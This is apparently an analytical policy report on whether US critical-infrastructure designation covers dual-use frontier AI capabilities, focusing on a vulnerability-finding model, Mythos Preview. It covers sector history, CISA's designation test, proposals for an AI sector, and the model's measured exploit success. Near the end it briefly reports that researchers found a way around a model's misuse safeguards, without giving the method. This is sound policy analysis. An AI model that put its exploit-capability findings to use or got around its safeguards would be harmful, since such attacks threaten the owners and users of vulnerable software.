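# Critical-infrastructure designation and AI capabilities that matter for national security: how to find the gap and how to fill it

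## What critical-infrastructure designation is and what it was built to do

Critical infrastructure usually means the systems a country cannot go without for long: electric power, drinking water, payments, hospitals, and telephone and internet networks. Private companies own much of it in the United States, and the federal government protects it mostly by working with those owners. Officials sort the industries into sectors, give each sector a lead federal agency, and run planning, warnings and help through that agency. Designation officially places an industry, company or asset within this arrangement.

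Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, does not fit neatly into critical-infrastructure designation. Some of these models can find serious flaws in widely used software, which helps both people who repair the software and people who want to break into it. Such a capability can matter a great deal to national security even if switching off the model would not stop any essential service. Whether designation misses such capabilities, and what a government might do about them instead, depends on what Congress and successive presidents built designation to do.

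### The definition, and harm through loss

Congress set the governing definition of critical infrastructure in the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act, which it passed as one section of the USA PATRIOT Act in the weeks after the September 11, 2001, attacks. The definition, now at 42 U.S.C. 5195c, covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual," so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

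To apply the statutory definition, an official has to imagine losing the asset. For a large electrical substation, the official supposes that it burns down or that an intruder shuts it off, traces the failures to the pumps, hospitals and businesses that draw on it, and judges whether the combined effect would be debilitating for the nation or merely bad for one town. The Congressional Research Service's long review *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes the statutory language as asset-centric and consequence-oriented, and connects it with the counterterrorism worries of 2001.

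The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) later applied the same idea with thresholds. After 2009, it screened states' nominations for its priority list by four consequences of losing the asset: deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation, and effects on national security. By May 2021, the list held 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top tier.

The words "or virtual" matter for AI because they mean that software can qualify without a physical facility. But the official still has to consider what would happen if the system were lost. The definition gives little guidance on harm that a system does to outsiders while working perfectly.

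### How presidents built the sectors

The statute defines critical infrastructure but doesn't list the sectors, which presidents set by directive. President Clinton began in 1998 with Presidential Decision Directive 63, which required agencies to work with private owners to protect against physical and cyber attack, and to avoid new regulation where feasible. In December 2003, President George W. Bush issued Homeland Security Presidential Directive 7, which formalised the sectors and required agencies to identify and protect the most important assets.

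DHS's first attempts to list critical assets went badly. It asked the states for nominations, and its database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City entered its subway stations individually. DHS's inspector general found no assurance that the database included the truly critical assets. This episode is relevant to any proposal for a register of critical AI assets.

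President Obama replaced the Bush directive in February 2013 with Presidential Policy Directive 21. Hurricane Katrina had shown that a flood could cause the kind of damage planners had feared from terrorists, and the emphasis moved from guarding listed assets to resilience, the ability to keep a service running through any hazard. The 2013 framework had 16 sectors, and there are still 16. In 2018 Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within DHS to coordinate the effort. A defence act for fiscal year 2021 wrote the lead agencies' duties into law under the agencies' present name, sector risk management agencies. The Congressional Research Service lists them as follows.

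| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| Homeland Security with the General Services Administration | Government facilities |
| Homeland Security with Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
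| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 22, of 30 April 2024, replaced the Obama directive. DHS had considered adding sectors for space and the bioeconomy in a 2021 review but did not formally recommend either, and Biden kept the list at 16. The memorandum made CISA's director the national coordinator, required a national risk management plan every two years, and restored some of the emphasis on identifying particular assets. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024) points out that the memorandum also moved away from the purely voluntary approach of the Clinton years by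 stressing minimum security requirements.

### Whether Memorandum 22 is still in force

Memorandum 22 is probably still in force, but it has been placed under review. In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14239, published as the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), which directed the national security adviser to review the memorandum and other policies and recommend changes where appropriate. The recommendations were due by 14 September 2025. Five months later, the Congressional Research Service could not establish whether the adviser had delivered them.

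The next public step was the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), released in June. It says the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility" and calls for simpler governance across the sectors, with fewer advisory bodies and clearer roles. It does not mention or cancel Memorandum 22. That same month, Trump rescinded a different Biden memorandum, on the security of military and intelligence networks. The order rescinding it, the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), names the documents it cancels, and Memorandum 22 is not among them. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that this administration says so when it withdraws such a document.

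Under its October 2026 strategy, CISA still plans to work through sector risk management agencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026). No replacement for Memorandum 22 had appeared publicly by early December 2026, but presidents don't have to publish national security memoranda, so it could have been revised in secret.

Some parts of the framework are easier to undo than others. The 2001 definition, CISA and the lead agencies' basic duties rest on acts of Congress. A president could revoke the list of 16 sectors, and anything else that rests on Memorandum 22 alone, without going through Congress.

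### What designation brings, and what it leaves to other laws

Each critical-infrastructure sector has a lead federal agency whose job includes understanding the industries in it. That agency is the owners' day-to-day contact in government, provides specialist expertise, and writes the sector's risk assessment and risk management plan. CISA writes the risk assessment that covers all sectors. Each sector has also had a pair of councils, one of officials and one of companies, though DHS ended the legal framework for their confidential meetings in March 2025. Owners can ask CISA for free services such as vulnerability scanning, intrusion monitoring and visits from security advisers.

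These benefits depend on the staff who provide them. The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2026 would have cut CISA from 3,294 to 2,324 full-time positions and its spending on work with sector partners from about $100 million to $38 million. Congressional appropriators proposed smaller cuts. By June 2026 CISA was hiring again, with 329 positions to fill.

Designation does not by itself bring a general power to regulate. Pipelines, for example, had long been part of the framework, and Congress had separately given the Transportation Security Administration authority to regulate their operators. The agency preferred voluntary standards and left that authority unused for years. After a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company in 2021 disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week, the agency issued binding directives requiring operators to report incidents,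 name a cybersecurity coordinator and submit risk assessments. Its power to issue them came from the Homeland Security Act rather than from designation.

The chemical industry is a closer parallel to AI, because the fears there included theft of a legitimate product to make a weapon. DHS ran a mandatory programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, to keep terrorists from exploiting chemical plants. Congress let the programme lapse in July 2023, although the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it. Chemicals remained a designated sector, but the government lost its power to compel the plants, and CISA's inspectors could only offer advice. The one part of the framework that dealt directly with misuse therefore depended on a separate statute, and designation did not replace that power when the statute expired.

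Congress can still attach duties to designation. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires certain companies in the sectors to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, and judges can impose longer sentences on hackers who disrupt critical infrastructure. But the reporting duty also needs an implementing rule. CISA proposed one in April 2024, and in June 2026 its acting director, Nick Andersen, could not say when it would be final, according to CyberScoop's *CISA is rethinking how it prioritizes risks and vulnerabilities* (2026).

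It is hard to judge how well the voluntary core works, partly because hardly anyone has measured it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found in 2023 that only one lead agency, the Environmental Protection Agency, had procedures to track whether its efforts were effective. Officials at the lead agencies complained that they had little or no dedicated money for the work and that, because participation was voluntary, they could not see much of their sectors' security.

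### Attempts to look past sectors

Sectors are a crude way to find what matters, since a power failure spreads beyond the energy sector. CISA therefore drew up a list of 55 national critical functions, such as supplying water, shortly after its founding. It groups them under four verbs: connect, distribute, manage and supply. An analyst starts with a function, traces the systems it needs in any sector, and looks for the points where one failure would spread.

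CISA's definition of these functions is a little wider than the statute's. It covers their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction", which includes a service that keeps running but gives wrong results, such as a payment system that records false balances. The function still has to fail the people who rely on it, but a model that helps an intruder break into somebody else's network may be working correctly.

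Memorandum 22 instead ordered CISA to identify particular organisations, called systemically important entities, that control infrastructure whose failure could cause "nationally significant and cascading negative impacts" on security, the economy or public health. The list is meant to help agencies decide where to focus first. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA in the Driver's Seat Over Critical Infrastructure* notes that it is not public.

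Andersen has bluntly criticized an earlier list of this kind, the "Section 9" entities under a 2013 executive order. He told an audience in June 2026 that officials would congratulate a company on its status, but little measurable came of it. He wants to talk to owners about specific functions and the assets that support them. At a major bank, he said, the process that supports bulk payments and the branch two blocks away are "apples and oranges". This is a sensible correction, and it makes the framework better at ranking things by the damage their failure would do, which is what it was already used for.

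### Three questions about AI that are easy to confuse

People who call for AI to be "secured" as critical infrastructure may have any of three problems in mind. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (2026), CISA's October 2026 strategy includes national coordination to secure superintelligence, a phrase that could cover all three.

One problem is how to protect AI companies and data centres as assets. If a foreign intelligence service corrupted a model that thousands of businesses had built their software on, or took its provider offline, the developer would be a victim and the harm would reach everyone who depends on it. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes this case for an AI critical-infrastructure sector, using a four-part test that CISA proposed for new sectors. The government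 has not created such a sector. A federal statement of 2 December 2026, quoted in The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026), lists AI developers and cloud companies separately from "our critical infrastructure providers".

A second problem is how to manage AI inside infrastructure that the government has already designated. A utility might use a model to predict which grid equipment will fail, or a hospital might use one to read scans, and the model might be wrong. Lead agencies have begun to assess these risks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reviewed the 17 assessments they wrote for the 16 sectors and one subsector, under a Biden order that gave them 90 days. All 17 identified uses of AI, but none measured the level of risk, which requires estimating both how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. Only one estimated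 likelihood.

The remaining problem, and the main subject from here on, is how to govern what a model can do to others. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, found thousands of high- and critical-severity software vulnerabilities, while models a year earlier had found them in single or double digits. A hospital whose software contains one of those flaws could be harmed even if it doesn't own, use or depend on the model. CISA's guidance to the lead agencies included "attacks using AI" among its risk categories, but the framework treats such attacks as one more threat for the hospital's owner to prepare for, and the company that built the model may have no part in that preparation.

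## Testing whether an AI developer, data centre or model fits a sector

Anyone who proposes to bring AI into the critical-infrastructure framework has to say whether the government would designate data centres, the companies that train frontier models, or the models themselves. CISA's test for proposed sectors gives very different results for these three candidates.

### CISA's test

Congress ordered a review of the sector list in section 9002(b) of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021. CISA led the work, and the Department of Homeland Security (2021) addressed the resulting report to the president. An appendix gives five questions to ask about a proposed sector:

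- Is it a logical collection of assets, systems or networks?
- Does it provide a common function to the economy, government or society?
- Could disruptions to it have a debilitating impact on security, the economy, or public health or safety?
- Does it face risks that existing mechanisms, policies or governance structures do not fully address?
- Do its key stakeholders need to keep up a partnership beyond any they already have?

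Americans for Responsible Innovation combines the questions about assets and function, so its test has four conditions: a coherent sector, a debilitating effect from disruption, a governance gap, and a benefit from coordination. This shorter version is easier to apply and omits nothing important.

If the answer to every question is yes, CISA is supposed to recommend designation. But the department describes the process as a deliberation, "not a fixed algorithm". CISA supplies the analysis, and the agencies and companies with a stake then try to agree on the answers. Even if every answer is yes, the result is only advice, because under the U.S. Code the Secretary of Homeland Security reviews the sector list and recommends changes to the president. The Secretary must do this at least every five years, so the next review is due around the end of 2026, counting from the report's date of 12 November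 2021.

"Sectors are not distinctions of different types of risk," the Department of Homeland Security wrote in the report. A sector is a group of things that do a job for the country. A dual-use capability is something a model can do that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. It looks more like a type of risk, so it is harder to fit into a sector.

### Three cases

CISA wrote the test for whole sectors, so the fair way to apply it to AI developers, data centres or models is to ask how well a sector made up of them would meet it.

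| Condition | Large AI data centre | Frontier developer | Unreleased model with strong cyber capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent sector | Passes | Unclear: overlaps with information technology | Fails |
| Debilitating if disrupted | Passes for some sites | Unclear | Fails |
| Governance gap | Passes | Probably passes | Passes |
| Benefit from coordination | Passes | Unclear | Unclear |

**A large AI data centre** is the easiest case. Its servers, cooling plant and power equipment are plainly assets, and they supply computing to customers. The only difficulty with coherence is deciding where to draw the boundary, because the same building may run AI in one hall and ordinary company email in the next.

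Whether losing a data centre would be debilitating depends on the work it does. If a site only trains new models, a month's outage would delay a company's next product, which would be expensive for the company but probably bearable for the country. Losing a site that serves hospitals or military planners is more worrying, especially if they can't move their work elsewhere. *Securing the Stack* (2026), from the American Security Project, a Washington research group, puts available data-centre capacity at about 1 per cent, so moving may be difficult.

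A data-centre failure could also hurt people who never use AI, by disrupting the local electricity grid. The group warns that an attacker who manipulated the workloads at a single large site could make its power demand surge or drop by more than 100 megawatts, which might set off failures across that grid. Data centres have already disconnected unexpectedly from the grids that serve Texas and the eastern United States.

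There is a governance gap, but it is easy to exaggerate because some rules already apply. Cloud companies that host federal systems must meet the security rules of FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services. Those rules don't cover a private utility's AI system in a commercial data centre, which is subject to a mix of state laws, sector rules and voluntary guidelines. According to the American Security Project, no federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres, and no agency leads the response when someone attacks one. Coordination between agencies would also help, since the companies that supply a site's electricity, water and fibre deal with different agencies.

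**A frontier developer** is harder to place in a sector. A handful of companies offer general-purpose models that other businesses build on, which is arguably a common function. But these companies also sell access to software over the internet, as much of the information technology sector already does.

The evidence on disruption mostly shows how widely AI is used. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2024 survey in which 64 per cent of federal employees said they used AI applications at least several times a week, and a 2025 survey in which 51 per cent of professional software developers used AI tools daily. Neither figure measures what would stop working if one developer's service were unavailable for a week. Some customers would switch to a rival, and others would do the work more slowly. The figures are also old for such a fast-changing industry, and dependence has probably grown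 since, so the answer could shift towards yes.

The risk of corruption is a stronger argument for designating a model than the risk of an outage. In July 2025 an attacker slipped malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. They failed to run only because of a syntax error. An official could reasonably count a successful attack of this kind on a widely used model as a disruption.

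Theft fits a test based on disruption much less well. A developer's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation points to a RAND study that identified 38 ways to attack them. If a foreign intelligence service used one of these to copy the weights and left the original files untouched, the developer's service would keep running and its customers would notice nothing. The country might have suffered a serious security loss without any disruption.

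On governance, the group argues that no existing authority covers the industry's security risks on a scale that matches its importance. That is probably right for the industry as a whole. The need for a designation to improve coordination is less clear, because officials have already started some coordination without one. In April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy told agencies to share information with AI companies about large-scale distillation, in which a rival queries a model repeatedly and trains a copy on the answers. There are also so few frontier developers that the government can quickly call every important one, so a council may add less than it does in the water sector, where it helps thousands of utilities hear from the government.

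**An unreleased model with strong cyber capability** fits worst. Suppose a model can find serious software flaws, as Claude Mythos Preview can, and only its developer's staff have access to it. The model might count as a system, but it provides no common function to the economy, government or society, because nobody outside the company relies on it.

The model does even worse on the disruption test. If a fire destroyed every copy, the developer would lose a great deal of money, but no hospital or power company would lose a service. The security danger comes from the model working well for the wrong person after a theft, a careless release or a failure of the safeguards. The test measures the harm from losing something, but losing the model would remove this danger and might be the safest outcome.

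The model does have a governance gap, perhaps a larger one than the data centre's, but that isn't enough because the test requires a yes on every condition. The coordination question has a subtler flaw. It covers stakeholders within the proposed sector, while the software maintainers, hospitals and utilities that most need a warning are outside it.

Officials could still bring the model under designation in two ways, but both have limits. They could define the sector broadly enough that the model counts as one of its developer's assets. A lead agency could then usefully help protect the weights from theft, but designation would not require the developer to tell the agency what the model can do, or give the agency a say over its release. Officials could also wait until defenders depended on the model to find and repair flaws, when losing it might be debilitating. But the model would then qualify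 because it was useful, some time after its capacity for harm had first mattered.

### Two proposals for a new sector

The Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal, published in August 2026, would designate the whole AI industry. Its sector has four components: model development, including weights and evaluation systems; computing infrastructure such as data centres; the design and manufacture of specialised chips; and the platforms that deliver AI services to customers. Power lines and fibre built specifically for AI computing would also count.

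This breadth puts chip factories and online chatbots in the same AI supply chain, even though they face different threats and their operators would want different things from a lead agency. It might also leave a transmission line built for a data centre with two lead agencies, one for energy and one for AI.

The group expects that, after designation, a lead agency would write security standards for the industry with other agencies and the companies. The national risk management plan would cover AI, and officials would identify systemically important AI companies. The intelligence agencies would assess threats to the industry and share what they legally could. Companies would have to report incidents under the 2022 reporting act. The lead agency would also coordinate financing, faster permits and emergency economic powers such as those in the Defense Production Act.

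A presidential memorandum could provide some of this, including the lead agency, the place in the plan and the list of companies. It couldn't create binding standards for companies that Congress hasn't put under any agency's authority, as the history of the pipeline and chemical rules shows. The group partly accepts this, and separately asks Congress to direct CISA to set up a task force that would audit AI data centres and work with companies on enforceable standards.

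The proposal opens with Mythos, but most of its remedies would protect AI systems from attackers. The part that comes closest to dealing with capabilities would have CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology classify AI systems by how advanced they are, how people use them and what harm they could do. This classification is meant for deciding which companies belong in the sector, but the information would still be useful, and officials could collect it without creating a sector.

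In June 2026 the American Security Project made a narrower proposal, to designate AI data centres as the seventeenth sector and have CISA lead it. The sector would cover only facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI, a threshold taken from Executive Order 14318, a 2025 order on data-centre permits. The president could add the sector by amending or replacing Memorandum 22. The group also wants minimum cybersecurity standards, incident reporting for each facility, and a permanent body to coordinate the agencies responsible for water, energy, communications and AI data centres.

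This is the better use of designation. Officials can measure a megawatt threshold, and the proposal concentrates on keeping computing available, which is the kind of problem the framework handles. But it overstates what comes with sector status when it describes lead agencies as having authority to set minimum security requirements. Some agencies have that authority, but it comes from separate laws.

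Both groups cite an attack on 1 March 2026, when drones from Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps struck three Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project calls it the first publicly confirmed military attack on AI-capable data centres. Iranian state media said the strikes were meant to investigate whether the sites hosted US military and intelligence work.

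The strikes are good evidence that a hostile government will treat commercial data centres as military targets, but weaker evidence for creating a new US sector. Neither proposal describes an essential service in the United States failing as a result. The sites were also abroad, where, as the American Security Project acknowledges, no legal framework defines what protection Washington owes to privately owned AI infrastructure. The strikes have no bearing on dangerous capabilities, because the drones would have done the same damage whatever software the servers were running.

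### Reasons to refuse

Space and the bioeconomy (industries built on biological science) have already gone through this process as the two candidates in the 2021 review. Nextgov's *CISA Highlights Space, Bioeconomy as Possible New Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2022) reported that the review also suggested consolidating some existing sectors. In 2023, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that grew out of a congressional commission, argued for designating space systems because adversaries had attacked them and other sectors relied on them. Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo* (2024) reported that President Biden's memorandum added neither space nor the bioeconomy.

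According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, senior officials saw little sense in a separate sector for space because it was already part of so many others, and they did not think the risks to the bioeconomy were distinctive enough to justify one. The group argues that AI, by contrast, lacks the regulators that space already has and faces unusual threats such as poisoned training data and stolen model weights.

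The reply works fairly well against the bioeconomy precedent. It is less convincing on space, because the officials' stated objection was that space cut across every other sector, and the group bases its own case for AI on how thoroughly AI is used in government, finance, energy and software. If that objection was a good reason to leave space out, it counts against AI too. But the officials may have been wrong about space.

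A new sector also needs a lead agency. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* reports that Jessica Maksimov, who helped write the August proposal, prefers CISA because it already works across departments. In the same article, Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, predicts that agencies will fight over the role. The Commerce and Treasury departments have been prominent in the Trump administration's AI policy, and Hayden recalls that the attempt to create a space sector was "as complicated as trying to find an owner". All the agencies with a stake have to agree on the lead before a designation can go through.

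CISA's criteria don't settle which agency should lead. They favour one with technical expertise, the industry's trust, and enough money and staff, but different agencies could be strongest on each. The Department of Homeland Security already leads or co-leads most of the sectors, and its 2021 report cautioned against relying too much on any one department.

Some AI companies may not need a new sector. Hayden expects the government to cover frontier models eventually, either through a new sector or through existing ones such as information technology. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, also expects the government to designate companies like OpenAI and Anthropic eventually. But he warns against adding another sector and requiring it to work like the others, because the existing 16 are "all over the place" in how they function.

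An AI subsector within information technology would be a smaller step than a full AI sector. In 2017 the Secretary of Homeland Security gave election infrastructure a place in the framework this way, by making it a subsector of government facilities. The main drawback is that subsectors have no agreed definition, and sectors handle them very differently.

Another danger is calling too many things critical. The 2021 report noted that the United States already had well above the average number of sectors in a 2018 survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and that having too many could fragment the government's efforts. Similarly, Brookings' *Building greater resilience and capacity in the US national security industrial base* (2025) observes that nearly every agency and industry wants the label "national security", and that a label that covers everything no longer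 helps officials set priorities.

Brookings proposes treating a supply chain as a national security matter only when it meets three conditions: an adversary's disruption of it would rapidly threaten lives, defence or essential parts of the economy; substitutes are not available quickly; and neither allies nor new domestic investment could fill the gap in time. The paper covers physical supply chains and deliberately leaves out most cyber questions, so it does not settle whether AI qualifies, but its condition about substitutes is a useful addition to CISA's test. A cluster of data centres might meet that condition while spare computing capacity is so scarce. A single developer would be less likely to meet it as long as customers could switch to a competitor.

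AI companies also might not gain much from the partnership. The Congressional Research Service reports mixed assessments of existing partnerships, some of which have drawn little interest while others have helped build active communities. Free vulnerability scans are valuable to a small water utility, but a company that spends billions of dollars on computing can buy its own and would probably care more about classified warnings of who is trying to break in.

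### Adding a company without adding a sector

CyberScoop also reports that CISA's director can now add individual companies to existing sectors. If that were literally true, much of the argument over a new sector would be unnecessary, because the director could simply add OpenAI or Anthropic to the information technology sector.

The power seems to be narrower. It comes from ANCHOR-CI, a set of councils that DHS announced in mid-2026 for confidential talks between government and industry. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, by former CISA official Kelly Rae Murray, explains that CISA approves the councils and their members and that the director can appoint further participants. In CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, Kolasky also describes the change as authority over who participates. Under the old arrangement, companies largely chose their own representatives.

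So the director can give an AI company a seat on a council, but neither Murray nor Kolasky mentions a separate power to decide that the company's assets meet the statutory definition of critical infrastructure, or to change what a sector covers. A seat would not by itself put a company under a regulator.

A seat may be enough for some purposes, though. ANCHOR-CI allows for industry councils as well as sector councils, and Murray names data-centre operators among the businesses that have not clearly belonged anywhere. According to AFCEA, an association for defence communications and technology professionals, members can include organisations in emerging industries. Supporters of a new sector will therefore find one of CISA's questions harder to answer, because they have to show that AI companies need a partnership beyond those already available. ANCHOR-CI is too new for anyone to know how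 well it will work.

### What the UK changed

The UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure on 12 September 2024. This was its first addition since 2015, when it added space and defence as sectors. The US government declined to make space a separate sector in 2024.

The immediate changes were modest. The government promised a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats to data centres, priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre, and help coordinating with the emergency services during an incident. It said, for example, that if a data centre holding National Health Service patient records were attacked, officials would step in to limit the effect on appointments and operations.

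Binding duties needed an act of Parliament, much as they would need an act of Congress in the United States. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, proposed to make data-centre operators take proportionate security measures and report serious incidents. It set the threshold at 1 megawatt of capacity, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for itself. The American Security Project uses a threshold of 100 megawatts because it wants to pick out the few largest AI sites, while the UK set out to protect data storage and processing of every kind.

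The UK definition of critical national infrastructure also covers "loss or compromise", which is slightly broader than the incapacity or destruction in the US statute. It would clearly cover a data centre that kept running while an intruder altered patient records, but not a model that found flaws in another company's software, even if the developer had trained the model in a designated building. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests what advanced models can do, examines that kind of danger, and its work doesn't depend on the data-centre designation.

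## Identifying the AI capabilities that designation leaves out

The capability gap is the set of security-relevant AI capabilities that critical-infrastructure designation does not cover. An unreleased model that is good at finding software flaws seems to fall into this gap, because it fits CISA's test for new sectors poorly. But the general argument for a gap combines several claims, some better supported than others, and some describe problems the framework already handles.

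### What the argument claims

The central claim is that designation guards against a service failing, while a dual-use capability can do harm by working. This is right about the statute but easy to overstate, because the harm often ends with a service failing anyway. The victim's lead agency then has a role, even though designation misses the capability that caused the harm.

The government's first public response to Claude Mythos Preview followed this pattern. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met Wall Street leaders in Washington. According to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were protecting their systems. Treasury is the lead agency for the financial services sector, and it did its job quickly.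 But the meeting could only change what the banks did. Espionage is a harder case because a spy who uses a model to copy files may never interrupt a service.

Such a capability also crosses sectors. Mythos Preview found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and banks, hospitals and power companies all use that software. But CISA leads the information technology sector and coordinates the other 15, so it is the natural agency to handle flaws in software that every sector uses. The claim that crossing sectors leaves the capability without a lead agency is therefore only half right.

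CISA was late to get the model. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on 21 April that Anthropic had briefed CISA, which still had no access. The National Security Agency was already using the model, although its parent department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models by agreement with developers, was reportedly testing it. CISA had full access by mid-June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), but the White House had not yet set clear terms for using the model.

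It's hard to know how much of this to blame on the framework. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and Axios could not establish whether the agency's turmoil had slowed it down. With more staff and less turmoil, CISA might have had the model in April. It would still have needed Anthropic's consent, because leading a sector gives an agency no right to see what a developer has built. The claim therefore holds in a narrower form, which is that several agencies have an interest in the capability but none has authority over the developer by virtue of leading a sector. The claim would be stronger for a model that also helped with biological weapons, because agencies that have nothing to do with software would then have an interest too.

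Supporters of the argument also point out that a capability can be copied. Outsiders can steal the weights or get into the service that runs the model. CSO Online's *CISA last in line for access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that members of a private online group had gained access to Mythos Preview within weeks of its launch. Rivals can also build their own models. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Independent development probably matters most over a year or two, because better security at Anthropic would not prevent it.

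There is very good evidence that a capability can exist before any customer depends on it. Anthropic's researchers had been testing Mythos Preview for about a month when the company announced it, and no essential service relied on it during that time. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) says that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for its hacking skills, which emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Only a month before the announcement, the company had described its previous model as far better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them. A government that sorted models by their intended purpose would have misclassified this one, and could have learned of its hacking skills only by testing it or hearing from the people who had.

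The remaining claim is that AI models change faster than the government's planning for critical infrastructure. Memorandum 22 calls for a national risk management plan every two years. Help Net Security reports that under CISA's October 2026 strategy, the agency will start reviewing its core services within 60 days, submit an implementation plan within 180 days and report on progress within a year. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, then versions 5.1 and 5.2 by December.

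CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, conceded part of this point at a conference in May, when he said that "traditional mechanisms" could not keep up with the number of flaws that people would now discover, according to Federal News Network's *'Detect, understand, respond' driving OMB, CISA's latest cyber efforts* (2026). The time available to respond is also shrinking. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview could produce working code that exploits a newly disclosed flaw in hours instead of weeks.

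But agencies can respond quickly even when the plan is slow, as Treasury's meeting with the banks showed. They can send a warning in an afternoon. A two-year cycle does harm mainly by delaying changes to who has which duties.

### What Anthropic measured in Mythos Preview

The best-known result comes from a test on Firefox. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, and Mozilla had fixed all of them in the next version. The researchers then measured how often a model could turn those flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway on 29 more.

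The test was easier than a real attack because it used a stand-in for part of the browser and left out the sandbox, a barrier meant to keep a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, not distinct flaws or ways into an ordinary user's machine. It is useful for comparing the two models, because both faced the same task and one did far better.

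A broader test supports the same conclusion. Carlini and colleagues ran their models against roughly a thousand open-source projects, once at each of about 7,000 points where data enters the software. They graded the worst result on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of the program's behaviour. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

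Ten successes in 7,000 runs is a low rate, but runs are cheap. A thousand runs searching OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen other findings. The model's discoveries were not mostly trivial, either. Outside experts reviewed 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its rating of the flaw's severity in 89 per cent of cases.

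The model did sometimes fail. For example, it found a flaw in a program that cloud companies use to keep customers' systems apart, but could not produce a working exploit for it.

The most worrying result for national security may be that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. Carlini and colleagues don't report how often this happened. If it is at all typical, far more people than just experts could mount a sophisticated attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks concerned the team most and was one of the main reasons for restricting the release.

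### Who got the model, and under what authority

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the work.

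Anthropic then tried to add about 70 companies to the programme. The White House opposed the plan in late April, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). On 2 June, after several weeks of working with the government and others, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, with power, water and health care better represented than before.

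Anthropic chose these partners much as the government compiles its lists of critical assets. In effect, a private company drew up its own list of critical organisations, with its own threshold for the consequences of an attack. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on the software of most partners could affect more than 100 million people, and it required each newcomer to meet its security standards.

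A week later Anthropic released two versions of a stronger model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5, for a small number of Glasswing partners, had fewer. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either one. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order did not cover Mythos Preview.

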